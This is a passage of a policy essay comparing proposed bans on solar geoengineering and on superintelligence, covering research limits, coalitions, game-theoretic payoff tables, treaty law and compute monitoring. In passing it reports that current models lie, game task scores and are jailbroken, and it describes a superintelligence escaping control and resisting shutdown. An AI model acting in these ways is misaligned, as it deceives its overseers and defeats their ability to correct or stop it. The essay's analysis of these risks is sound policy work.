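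Parson, Buck and colleagues argue in *Toward an evidence-informed, responsible, and inclusive debate on solar geoengineering* (2024) that rejecting public research and consultation in advance "would deprive future policy-makers of knowledge and capability" they need to limit climate risk safely and fairly. The paper appeared in the journal that had published the non-use proposal. Its argument also applies to governments that want to refuse solar geoengineering, because it is hard to keep refusing under pressure if nobody can show that spraying would do harm.

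Many climate scientists support research on solar geoengineering. In February 2023 more than 60, including the former NASA scientist James Hansen, signed an open letter in favour of studying sunlight reflection, including through small field experiments, but said they were not endorsing its use. Another open letter that year, the *Call for Balance*, also defended research. Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, is not enthusiastic about deployment either. In 2013 he and David Keith, later a leader of the cancelled Harvard experiment, proposed a moratorium on large-scale interventions that would have still allowed small experiments.

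In place of the non-use agreement, Parson and colleagues propose five things:

1. Assess the risks and benefits of solar geoengineering alongside the risks of climate change and of other responses to it.
2. Distinguish the risks of research from those of deployment, and govern them differently.
3. Treat uncertainties and conflicting results even-handedly.
4. Use normalisation, which the campaign wants to prevent, as a way to get the technology properly assessed and governed.
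5. Bring many more countries into the discussion.

Two of the five co-authors, Buck and Nicholson, had already described what such research might look like. In *Solar geoengineering research in the global public interest* (2023), they proposed a global research network to replace the existing system of individual scientists pursuing their own projects with private money, which they considered inadequate.

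It is hard to say how much knowledge would be lost under the non-use agreement. According to Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (2026), the field still consists mainly of modelling. None of the five commitments mentions modelling, so the clearest loss would be data from outdoor experiments. A balloon flight could show, for example, how quickly particles clump together in a real plume, which matters because larger particles reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall sooner. Public funding would also end for any work that counted as development. If signatories objected to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assessing the subject, they might get no trusted summary of the remaining modelling.

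### What research might do, and what it could not settle

The campaign's first reply is that solar geoengineering research is not neutral. At the launch, its organisers argued that such research was no "Plan B" and would "simply delay and derail current global climate policies", according to Utrecht University's *Global coalition of leading scientists calls for International Non-Use Agreement*. In Legal Planet's *Should There Be a ‘Non-Use’ Agreement on Solar Geoengineering?* (2023), one signer explained that modellers assume an ideal deployment, and their results make a cheap remedy look available. The signer had seen exaggerated promises about carbon removal have a similar effect.

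There is little evidence for this political prediction. According to Physics Today, public opposition has stopped some visible experiments while similar work has gone ahead in less visible settings, and funding for the field is growing rapidly. Parson's side can take this as a sign that blocking open research makes it less visible. The campaign can answer that this shows how quickly the field is gaining momentum, and that its proposed agreement would also ban the less visible experiments, at least in the countries that sign it.

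The second reply is that nobody can learn the most important things before deployment. Biermann and colleagues point to deep disagreement over whether anyone could fully understand the risks in advance, or even trace particular effects to the spraying afterwards. If the monsoon failed while a programme was under way, India might blame the particles and the countries doing the spraying might blame normal variation in the weather. A small test with a kilogram of chalk can show how particles behave in a plume, but not what a million tonnes would do to rainfall in Asia. Finding that out would require years of spraying at scale, which would amount to deployment.

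The campaign repeated the point in May 2026, after the United Nations Environment Programme published a working paper that found solar geoengineering not viable as a climate response but favoured more research. The Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement's *Precaution Means Non-Use* (2026) quotes the working paper's own description of field experiments as "inherently limited in scope". It also argues that the decisive risks are political and that better models cannot settle them. It therefore puts the burden on developers to prove that the technology is both safe and governable.

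Parson anticipated this argument before the campaign began, in the *Science* article *Geoengineering*. Parson accepted the objections to research as valid concerns, but argued that they were framed so that rejecting research became "an axiom, not a conclusion based on evidence". This criticism seems right about safety. If developers must prove the technology safe but may not test it outdoors, and a small test could not prove it safe anyway, then no permitted research could end the moratorium, and it would be permanent in practice.

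This criticism is less fair to the political objection. Biermann and colleagues call solar geoengineering ungovernable "within the current international political system". For that to change, they say, powerful states would need to put the technology under international institutions in which the most vulnerable countries held a veto. That may never happen, but diplomats could try to negotiate such an institution while the ban was in force, without any balloon experiments.

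The signer who wrote for Legal Planet would make the agreement a moratorium for roughly this reason, to leave time to work out whether fair governance is possible. The signer also thought that well-governed research, with a say for poorer countries and Indigenous peoples, might be persuasive enough to justify dropping the ban. The model is the international restriction on fertilising the ocean with iron, which has defined exceptions for legitimate science. Biermann and colleagues cite the same restriction as a precedent, although it is more lenient towards field research than the campaign's proposal.

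VanDeveer, Biermann and colleagues reply in *Three Pathways to Nonuse Agreement(s) on Solar Geoengineering* that the treaties on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons have not held back other research in those fields. This should reassure atmospheric chemists, but it doesn't answer the objection of Parson's group, who are worried about losing knowledge of solar geoengineering itself. A closer parallel would be the defensive work that the biological weapons treaty allows, such as developing vaccines against the agents it bans. A similar exemption could let governments study how to detect another country's spraying and measure its effects.

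Such an exemption would need tight wording because research presented as measurement could bring the technology closer, as the campaign fears. In *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Kushnir and three co-authors (2026) argue that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would require. One of the co-authors, Amyad Spector, co-founded Stardust, which develops reflective particles.

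### Building it to find out whether it is safe

Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised a similar problem about superintelligence when the Future of Life Institute released its statement in October 2025. The statement makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting the ban, and Ball asked how anyone could prove a superintelligence safe without first building it. He thought researchers could not rely on speculation and would have to build the system, or "at least big parts of it", and examine it in a confined setting.

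But the ban would forbid everyone from doing that, so governments would have to authorise an institution to do it on the world's behalf. That institution would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology ever made, and would be controlled by states that already have armies and police. Ball called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence", according to Marketing AI Institute's *AI Godfathers, Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry Agree on One Thing*.

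*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, collects the argument that followed. Ball said he objected to the wording about proving superintelligence safe, and would not have protested a statement against ever building it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who assumed the drafters had added that condition as a concession to people like Ball.

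Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, answered Ball the following month in Shapira's podcast debate *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He proposed that each company make a safety case, a quantitative argument that its system will not cause certain harms, which independent experts would accept or reject. Drug companies already have to persuade regulators in this way. He also cited nuclear power, where a company may not start building until it has calculated that a meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years.

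The nuclear example is the better of the two because the approval comes before the reactor exists. Engineers can do the calculation because they understand the physics and have tested the pumps, valves and steel separately. Ball made much the same point about aircraft. He said that regulators approve specific claims about parts, such as the chemistry of a turbine, and that nobody knows what the equivalent claims would be for a system that can do almost anything. Scher and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, agree that no one can be certain how today's models would behave in situations unlike their training. The drug example arguably helps Ball, because a company has to make a drug before it can run a clinical trial, whereas the superintelligence statement would forbid development as well as sale.

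Mowshowitz thinks "proof" is the wrong standard, because nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and society accepts small risks from most technologies. Dropping that standard would make the condition for ending the ban easier to meet, but researchers would still need evidence that the risk was small.

Ball was right that a conditional ban would probably lead to something like the sanctioned institution he fears. Besides progress on alignment, Scher and colleagues list among their possible conditions "a globally-monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution". They argue that the alternative is worse, because on the present course a private company would probably build superintelligence first, and perhaps one to ten people would control it.

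### Safety research without larger models

Ball also doubted that existing research could continue under the ban. Safety researchers study the models that developers build, and new models may behave in ways that earlier ones did not, so a pause could leave researchers working on outdated problems. Scher and colleagues accept much of this argument. They expect far harder alignment problems to appear only in highly capable systems, but see this as a reason to stop, because people might not survive a failure at that level. Ball draws the opposite conclusion mainly because he puts the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people far below 1%, while Tegmark puts the chance of losing control of an unregulated superintelligence above 90%.

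Researchers would still have plenty to do during a pause. The MIRI draft would keep today's models in use, and developers have not fixed those models' faults. Users can still get round the safeguards with cleverly written requests, and models sometimes lie or find ways to score well on a task without doing it. Researchers can work on these failures without a larger model, and they could also work on theory. In the launch release by Hardin, Yoshua Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", and they can start on that with mathematics and small models.

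This work could support a consensus that superintelligence is not yet safe if the methods kept failing on models far weaker than a superintelligence. Success would be harder to interpret, because a method that keeps a small model honest might fail on one that understands the method and has reasons to defeat it. The scientific condition in the superintelligence statement is therefore very hard to meet through permitted research, unless theorists find a guarantee that holds at any level of ability.

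The MIRI draft's restrictions on research into training methods could also cover some safety work. To justify them, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one trained with about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today, about 12 times GPT-4's total. A halt could not last decades under those conditions, so inspectors would also check that mid-sized runs used only approved methods. But some safety methods are training methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce better-rated ones, came partly out of safety research and also made chatbots much more useful. Under the draft, anyone who invented another such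 method would probably need permission to try it.

Several AI companies hope to have AI systems do much of the safety work, which might shorten the pause or make it unnecessary. Scher and colleagues call this an irresponsible gamble, because an early system might not be good enough to solve the problem, a better one would be more dangerous to build, and its developers could not be sure that it was trying to help. The idea looks more plausible than it did when they wrote, because AI now speeds up research inside the leading laboratories. But the Sanders-Casar bill would ban any system able to automate AI research, which would probably include systems that could automate safety research.

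Parson's proposal to govern research and deployment separately would be harder to apply to AI. Scientists can release a kilogram of particles and stop, leaving the atmosphere largely unchanged. A developer who trains a superintelligence to study it has already built the dangerous system, and anyone who steals the model file can run a copy. However, AI researchers have working systems to experiment on, while solar geoengineering researchers rely on computer models, laboratory work and observations of occasional volcanic eruptions.

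### Who would judge

The superintelligence statement does not name anyone to decide when "broad scientific consensus" exists. AI researchers are far from agreement. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. It is unclear how far that share would have to fall for consensus to exist, or whose opinion should count. Many of the people who best understand the most capable models work for the companies that sell them, and Tegmark wants judges with no money at stake, which would exclude these employees.

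Climate science has a recognised body for reporting what experts agree on, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. But signatories of the non-use agreement would promise to object if its assessments treated solar geoengineering as a policy option, which would restrict the body best placed to tell them that the evidence had changed.

"Strong public buy-in" could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature, and the statement does not specify which country's public must agree. Tegmark told Shapira that the vagueness was deliberate, and acknowledged that the signers had different reasons for signing. The retired admiral Mike Mullen worried about losing control, Steve Bannon about workers dependent on handouts, and religious leaders about human dignity. A proof that engineers could control a superintelligence might satisfy Mullen but not the others.

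Ball said that if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, he would not worry much about the results, though he would not support such a law. But he said a panel of unions and other interest groups, asked whether a model might eliminate jobs, could block one that was safe and useful. Tegmark agreed that this was a real danger and said he would be happy to start by requiring only that companies make a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government.

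The MIRI draft lets an Executive Council decide whether to end the halt. The council would start with the United States and China and could admit other powerful states. It might also end the halt for reasons unrelated to safety. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders may suspect a secret project of getting close to superintelligence, and would then have to weigh that danger against the danger of scrapping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

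## Who would be bound, and what happens if some refuse

The MIRI draft agreement begins with the United States and China because the companies most likely to build a superintelligence are there. The non-use agreement on solar geoengineering could begin without either country. Its proponents think a group of willing states could make the technology unattractive everywhere, whereas a ban on superintelligence protects nobody if one capable developer ignores it.

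### Whom each text addresses

The non-use agreement would be a treaty or joint declaration among governments. Biermann and colleagues write that it "would bind only those countries that signed it". Each signatory would then write the commitments into its own law, which would cover everyone on its territory, including foreigners. VanDeveer and colleagues give the example of Mexico, which banned aerosol experiments after the American start-up Make Sunsets carried one out there without the government's knowledge. But Mexican law cannot stop a Californian foundation from funding an experiment in another country. In such cases, the campaign relies on reputation, expecting donors, corporations and ambitious researchers to avoid a field that many governments have publicly rejected.

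The pause letter addressed AI laboratories first and governments second, without specifying which governments should act. It had no legal force, so a laboratory that ignored it risked only bad publicity.

The superintelligence statement is not addressed to anyone in particular. This probably helped it gather signatures, because people who want Congress to act alone and people who would accept only a worldwide treaty can both sign it. The lack of an addressee also means that no government or company can be accused of breaking it.

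The Sanders-Casar bill would bind people and companies subject to American law, including a large share of the world's frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. It would not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou, China. Roll Call reports that the bill would therefore require the new AI department to work with the State Department towards international agreements banning superintelligence. The domestic ban would not depend on those agreements. Sanders's data-centre bill would have more effect abroad because it includes an export ban.

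The Sobel bill would apply in the United Kingdom. It would cover Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, but few other frontier AI companies. A British ban would therefore do little by itself, and ControlAI, which drafted a similar bill, also campaigns for an international agreement.

Of the AI texts, only the MIRI draft is a treaty. Like any treaty, it would bind companies through its members' laws. Other countries would have to join after the first two, because a company could otherwise move its training runs to a data centre in a non-member country.

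### The case for a partial coalition

Biermann and colleagues expect a coalition of governments to influence people it cannot bind. Solar geoengineering has no customers yet, so its development depends on public agencies, foundations and a few investors. If dozens of governments declared that they would never use the technology, those funders would have less reason to pay for it, and young scientists would have less reason to specialise in it. Biermann and colleagues think this would also be true in countries outside the coalition.

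They also suggest that a coalition of the European Union, the African Union and "a few other developing countries" would bring majorities in international institutions within reach. The two unions include 81 of the United Nations' 193 members, so the coalition would need about 16 more countries to reach a majority of 97.

Environmental bodies usually decide by consensus, so majority support for a ban may not be enough to adopt one. In 2019 the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked a proposal for the United Nations Environment Programme to assess geoengineering. A non-use coalition could use the consensus rule to keep solar geoengineering out of a climate agreement, but its opponents could also use it to block a ban. African environment ministers called for a global non-use mechanism in 2023, and African countries repeated the demand at the UN Environment Assembly in February 2024.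 The assembly has considered two resolutions on solar geoengineering and adopted neither, according to Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a collection of articles for the Carnegie Endowment.

VanDeveer and colleagues, who include Biermann, describe three ways to build a coalition without the great powers. In one, campaign groups take the lead, as they did against landmines. Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, a small group of governments took up the cause, and a treaty followed in 1997. The United States never joined the treaty, but its own landmine policy became stricter over the years. VanDeveer and colleagues conclude that a ban can influence even a powerful state that rejects it.

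Events since then are less encouraging. In November 2024 the United States agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. They had accepted the ban for years even though Russia had never joined, but fear of Russia made them want the mines.

A region could also act together. Twelve African states negotiated the Bamako Convention, which forbids imports of hazardous waste into Africa, and about half of the continent's states have joined it. The convention is a good model for banning experiments, since a government can keep out a balloon team much as it can turn away a ship, but it is a poor model for preventing deployment, because particles released in the tropical stratosphere spread around the world and no African government could keep them out of its airspace.

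A few like-minded countries could also form a club and let others join later. Five European countries did this in 1985, when they agreed at Schengen to relax their border controls. VanDeveer and colleagues also cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which began with negotiations among eighteen countries and now includes nearly every state. But two of the eighteen were the United States and the Soviet Union, which submitted identical drafts in 1967. That process, in which two superpowers recruited the other countries, is closer to MIRI's plan than to the solar campaign's.

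### The free driver, and what cooling would cost

The most common objection to a partial coalition is that someone outside it will spray anyway. Cutting emissions is expensive and benefits everyone, so each country is tempted to be a free rider and leave the work to others. Solar geoengineering has the opposite "free driver" problem, in which whichever country wants the coolest climate could set the temperature for everyone, as SRM360's *Unilateral Deployment* explains.

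Recent estimates suggest the aircraft would cost less than previously thought. SRM360's *Planes for SAI May Be Closer and Cheaper Than Previously Thought* describes a 2026 design by the small American company Iris Aero for an uncrewed plane that would carry about seven tonnes of material to an altitude of 18 kilometres. The company thinks it could build two prototypes in three years for about $120 million. Preparing for mass production would take another three years and $1 billion. A fleet of 267 planes, each flying twice a day for 250 days a year, could deliver a million tonnes a year. The fleet would cost $5.34 billion to buy and about $930 million a year to fly.

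Those figures leave out airbases, insurance and the particles themselves. They also cover only a million tonnes a year, while offsetting about 1°C of warming would take ten million or more. Multiplying by ten gives roughly 2,700 planes costing $53 billion in total, and over $9 billion a year to fly them. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) and SRM360's *The Technical Feasibility and Costs of SAI* both put the direct cost of a large programme at tens of billions of dollars a year. Any large economy could afford that, and perhaps a few of the richest companies and individuals could too.

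But the main obstacle is obtaining the aircraft, not money. Horton and his co-authors consider a programme to lower global temperatures by 1°C by 2050, which they regard as too fast to be sensible but useful as an extreme case. It would need a fleet of large high-altitude aircraft that nobody makes today. They count ten states with the industry to develop them: the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan, Brazil, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Aerospace companies depend on their governments for orders and money, so a billionaire could not simply order the aircraft against a government's wishes. The Iris Aero plane would use an existing Rolls-Royce engine, but Horton told SRM360 that Rolls-Royce is part of the British and American defence industries, which would still limit who could start.

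A country with the aircraft would also have to withstand other countries' reactions. Horton and colleagues imagine India starting to spray against the wishes of both the United States and China. China could cut off the ingredients on which India's drug industry relies, or press Russia to withhold spare parts for India's armed forces, and either superpower could attack India's digital infrastructure. They conclude that only the United States and China could carry out such a programme against strong opposition. Parker (2018), in *Stopping Solar Geoengineering Through Technical Means*, describes a similar view: sanctions or threats of force might deter a small state, but there might be few ways to stop a determined powerful one. Nielsen (2025) also treats aerosol injection as a problem between the United States and China.

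The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports a finding, which Harvard publicised in November 2026, that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. This weakens the most alarming version of the free-driver argument, in which a desperate small country or an eccentric billionaire changes the climate for everyone.

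The problem remains for the non-use campaign, though. If the European Union and the African Union signed, the agreement would bind two of the ten states able to build the fleet, France and Germany, but neither of the two that could act against everyone else's wishes. The campaign's best answer is that nobody has built the aircraft yet, so a coalition that discouraged funding now could delay the technology by years, even if it could never stop an American fleet from taking off.

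SRM360 adds that even a superpower would have good reasons to seek partners. The benefits of cooling would be uncertain, take years to arrive, and go to the whole world, while the country doing the spraying would have to pay for it and face any sanctions at once. Lazard's collection notes that temperatures could begin to fall within months, but a cooler global average would not guarantee a better harvest in the country that paid for it. A government facing deadly heatwaves might still decide to take the risk.

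Both arguments apply best to a large, fast programme. A country could start small and expand over decades, or spray near the poles, where the stratosphere is low enough for existing aircraft to reach. SRM360 describes the polar method as less efficient but feasible, and more than ten countries might be able to use it. A programme that grew slowly might never provoke a response strong enough to end it.

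### Two Cold War precedents

The history of nuclear testing partly supports the campaign on holdouts. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. France and China refused to join. After years of protests and a case that Australia and New Zealand brought at the International Court of Justice, France announced in 1974 that it would move its tests underground. China did the same in 1980. Horton and colleagues credit an international norm against atmospheric testing, but also American pressure and secret technical help with testing underground. This partial coalition included both superpowers, which could offer the holdouts another way to get what they wanted. Even so, France took 11 years to change its policy and China took 17.

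The other precedent is an experiment on which the superpowers disagreed. In 1961 the US Air Force tried to put a belt of hundreds of millions of tiny copper needles into orbit, to reflect military radio signals around the world. Astronomers feared it would spoil their observations. The Soviet Union wanted other states to have an effective veto over such experiments, and threatened to destroy the belt by launching needles in the opposite direction. After a failed first launch, the Americans went ahead in May 1963 and completed the experiment.

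Diplomats later settled on a duty to consult other states, with no right of veto, and no state has ever formally invoked that duty. A ban on outdoor aerosol experiments would probably have as little effect on a superpower that rejected it. The Soviet threat also has a modern counterpart in counter-geoengineering, Biermann and colleagues' term for one country trying to cancel another's cooling.

### Why one AI holdout matters more

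French nuclear tests spread fallout across the Pacific, but the world could wait for France to stop. Campaigners against superintelligence do not expect a second chance. If a system escapes its makers' control and can resist every attempt to shut it down, other countries' compliance with the ban will not matter. Discouraging most funders is therefore not enough, since one company with enough chips and talent could still finish the work.

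A partial ban could still delay superintelligence. So many of the leading developers are American that a ban in the United States alone would stop much of the work at the frontier, and the remaining developers would need to make the next advances themselves. The United States might also keep advanced chips from them through export controls like those in the data-centre bill. But a lead of months or even a few years may not give enough time, because the MIRI draft says the alignment problem may take decades to solve.

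Opponents use the same facts to argue for going faster. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Donald Trump said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. According to Roll Call, he also repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. On this view, an American ban would give China the lead without making anyone safer. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

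The usual reply is that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable. Yudkowsky argued this in *Time* in 2023, and Tegmark calls the competition a suicide race for the same reason. The argument rebuts Trump's position only if control is likely to fail. A president who trusted American engineers to control the system could accept the argument and still want to build the system first.

The other reply is that China may also want to stop. Xi Jinping was on a state visit to Washington the week Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, and Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits including a ban on superintelligence. Others asked for less. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors without endorsing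 their ban, and had earlier called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between the two presidents.

Campaigners often argue that the Chinese Communist Party guards its power too closely to want a machine it could not command. There is some evidence of Chinese interest in limits. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, two of China's most prominent computer scientists, signed the superintelligence statement. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. But Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company was working towards superintelligence. A Chinese government that wanted both countries to stop would have to restrain its own companies as well as trust the American ones.

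### Two payoff tables

Simple game theory shows how the two problems differ. In each table below, two countries choose whether to hold back or go ahead, and each pair of numbers gives the result for country A and then for country B. The numbers are invented. Mutual restraint always gives both countries zero, and it is stable if neither could do better by going ahead alone.

For solar geoengineering, suppose A is a hot country that would gain 60 from cooling, while B fears for its rainfall and would lose 30. Spraying costs 20, which the two would share equally if both sprayed. In the last column, B punishes A for spraying alone. The punishment costs A 50 and B 10.

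| What the countries do | No punishment | B punishes A for spraying alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A sprays alone | 40, −30 | −10, −40 |
| B sprays alone | 60, −50 | 60, −50 |
| Both spray | 50, −40 | 50, −40 |

Without punishment, restraint is unstable, because A, the free driver, gains 40 by spraying alone and B can only complain. B has no reason to start spraying too, so there is no race.

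The threat of punishment makes restraint stable, because A would end up with −10 instead of 0 if it started. But A has to believe the threat, and once A has started, punishing it leaves B worse off (−40 instead of −30) unless the punishment makes A stop. B also has to be strong enough to do real damage, since a penalty of 10 would still leave A with a gain of 30. This is why Horton and colleagues think the United States and China could restrain India but cannot say whether either could restrain the other.

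Countries would refrain from solar geoengineering without being threatened if none expected to gain more from cooling than it would spend. The non-use campaign tries to bring that about by making the technology more expensive to develop and more embarrassing to use. Rising temperatures work against this because they increase what a hot country would gain from cooling.

For AI, suppose that if only one of two countries builds a superintelligence and keeps control of it, that country gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both build, each has an even chance of winning, and each loses 2 by racing. If the system escapes control, both countries lose 100, whoever built it. In the middle column, the winner always keeps control. In the last column, control fails half the time.

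| What the countries do | Winner keeps control | Control fails half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A builds alone | 10, −10 | −45, −55 |
| B builds alone | −10, 10 | −55, −45 |
| Both build | −2, −2 | −51, −51 |

The middle column is Trump's race. A does better by building whether B holds back (10 instead of 0) or builds (−2 instead of −10). The same is true for B, so both build and end up worse off than if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to stop would not hold here without some outside penalty, because each country would gain by cheating.

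In the last column, mutual restraint is stable because a country that broke the agreement would expect to lose 45, even if it won. But it is also stable for both to build. If A is sure that B is building, A does slightly better by building too (−51 instead of −55), because it might win and keep control. The countries would then be racing out of fear of each other, although each would prefer that both stop.

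With these numbers, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of losing control passes 1 in 11, or about 9%. The threshold is lower if the disaster is worse, and would fall to about 1% if the loss were 1,000 instead of 100. Ball's estimate of the danger is below both thresholds and Tegmark's is above both (though they were estimating slightly different events), so building alone would be worthwhile on Ball's estimate but not on Tegmark's.

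Just above the threshold, restraint is stable but fragile. If the chance of losing control is 10%, a country should hold back only if it is at least 88% sure that the other will too. If the chance is 50%, it should hold back if it is at least about 8% sure that the other will. Inspections would therefore matter most to governments that consider the danger real but fairly small.

The table also leaves out how a race would affect the risk of losing control. Two countries racing each other would probably test their systems less carefully than one without a rival. Suppose the chance that control fails is 50% when one country builds alone and 55% when a second joins. The second country would expect about −56 from joining and −55 from staying out, so it should stay out even after its rival had started. Trump's argument would then fail even if China had already refused to stop. But the extra five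 points would matter only to a government that already believed the 50% estimate.

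## How a breach would be detected and punished

A government that has agreed to restrictions will want to know whether others are complying and what it may do if they aren't. International law already provides part of the answer for solar geoengineering.

### Laws already in force

No treaty was written to control solar geoengineering, but several are relevant to it. *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering* (Gupta, Biermann and colleagues, 2024) reviews the treaties and decisions that a ban could build on. The most direct is a 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity that no geoengineering should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and governments have considered the environmental and social risks. The decision exempts small studies in a controlled setting if they need to gather specific data and their effects have been assessed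 beforehand. It is not legally binding, though people often call it a de facto moratorium, and the United States never joined the convention.

The London Protocol, which controls dumping at sea, has stricter rules on a different technology, ocean fertilisation. The restriction that the campaign cites as a precedent is a resolution the protocol's parties adopted in 2008, and it is also non-binding. A 2013 amendment would make the restriction binding and could cover other kinds of marine geoengineering. It needs ratification by two-thirds of the parties, and Gupta and colleagues counted six ratifications in 2024. Even in force, the amendment would regulate what people put into the sea, so it might stop someone from spreading reflective foam on the ocean but would not apply to aircraft in the stratosphere.

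The Environmental Modification Convention, in force since 1978, is the only binding treaty of the three, but it covers the least likely case. Its members agree not to make military or other hostile use of techniques that alter the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects" on another member. Peaceful uses remain legal. A government that sprayed aerosols to protect its own people from heatwaves would call that peaceful, even if the rains failed in a neighbouring country, and the neighbour would have to show that the spraying was hostile as well as harmful.

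Every state, whatever treaties it has signed, must also ensure that activities under its control respect the environment of other states. The International Court of Justice confirmed this general rule in 1996. A country harmed by someone else's spraying could rely on it, but would first have to prove that the spraying caused the harm.

Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, and other supporters of the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement published the fullest legal case for the campaign's position in *Earth System Governance* in November 2026. They start from recent advisory opinions in which international courts treated precaution as part of the care that states owe one another. Precaution ordinarily means holding off on an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. They share the campaign's view that only full-scale spraying could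 supply that evidence, so they conclude that international law already points to non-use.

They also deny that the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C goal could justify spraying. They read the goal as allowing little or no overshoot, so a world that went well past 1.5°C and then masked the excess warming would have failed to meet it.

This argument is serious but not settled law. Advisory opinions carry authority but aren't binding, and no international court has ruled on whether a state may cool the planet. A government could also use precaution to defend solar geoengineering, by arguing that unchecked warming is the greater unknown. Wewerinke-Singh's co-author Aarti Gupta explicitly contests that reading, which suggests that the campaign expects to face it.

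Nothing comparable exists for superintelligence. No treaty forbids it, and no intergovernmental body has adopted even a non-binding moratorium like the one on geoengineering. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating work that might lead to superintelligence. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risks and requires the developer to assess and reduce them, but it does not prohibit the training. American export controls on advanced AI chips were meant to keep the chips from rivals, though an AI treaty could use the same controls.

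### Watching the stratosphere

A programme large enough to cool the planet could not stay hidden for long. The Iris Aero fleet described earlier would make about 133,500 flights a year, and a fleet able to offset 1°C of warming would make at least ten times as many. Airliners fly at 10 to 12 kilometres, so hundreds of aircraft climbing to 18 kilometres every day would stand out on radar. Gupta and colleagues add that governments could tell dedicated spraying aircraft from others, and so could restrict their development as well as their use.

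The particles would also reveal the programme. Satellites followed the Pinatubo cloud around the world in 1991, and lasers on the ground can measure the height and thickness of an aerosol layer. But smaller volcanic eruptions add sulphur to the stratosphere every few years, so the particles alone might not reveal a modest programme in its first months, or show who was running it. Flight records and satellite pictures of airfields could provide the missing evidence.

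The earlier commitments in the non-use agreement are much harder to police. A balloon carrying a kilogram of chalk looks like any other research balloon, and its contents would be undetectable within days. Mexico's government did not know about the Make Sunsets release on its territory. Observing the atmosphere would not reveal laboratory work on particles or a grant for "development" described as atmospheric chemistry.

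For these cases, Gupta and colleagues suggest borrowing measures from other treaties. Governments could report research, patent applications and new technology to an international clearing house, as they already do for genetically modified organisms. They could send fact-finding missions, which the landmine treaty allows, or appoint independent experts to review each country's reports. Inspectors could visit sites, if they could tell permitted research from forbidden development. These measures would not catch a determined violator using a balloon, but they probably don't need to, because a single secret release would have no cooling effect and a country that wanted to go further would eventually need the aircraft.

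### Watching the chips

A training run takes place indoors and leaves nothing in the air, but its equipment can reveal it. The usual yardstick is the H100, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can spot a site of that size by its substations, transmission lines and waste heat. A cluster of sixteen H100s is much harder to spot because it draws only about as much power as a home charger for an electric car.

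The MIRI draft agreement sets its threshold for cluster size at 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips. That many H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident. Under the draft, a run needs approval above 10²² operations and is illegal above 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues calculated how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach these two main limits. They also estimated how soon after the treaty took effect a government could register all its clusters of each size.

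| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Under 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect real difficulty with sites below 100. A hidden cluster of 100 chips could exceed the main limit in four months. The draft's text is more optimistic about detection than the table is. It gives each country 120 days to declare everything above 16 chips.

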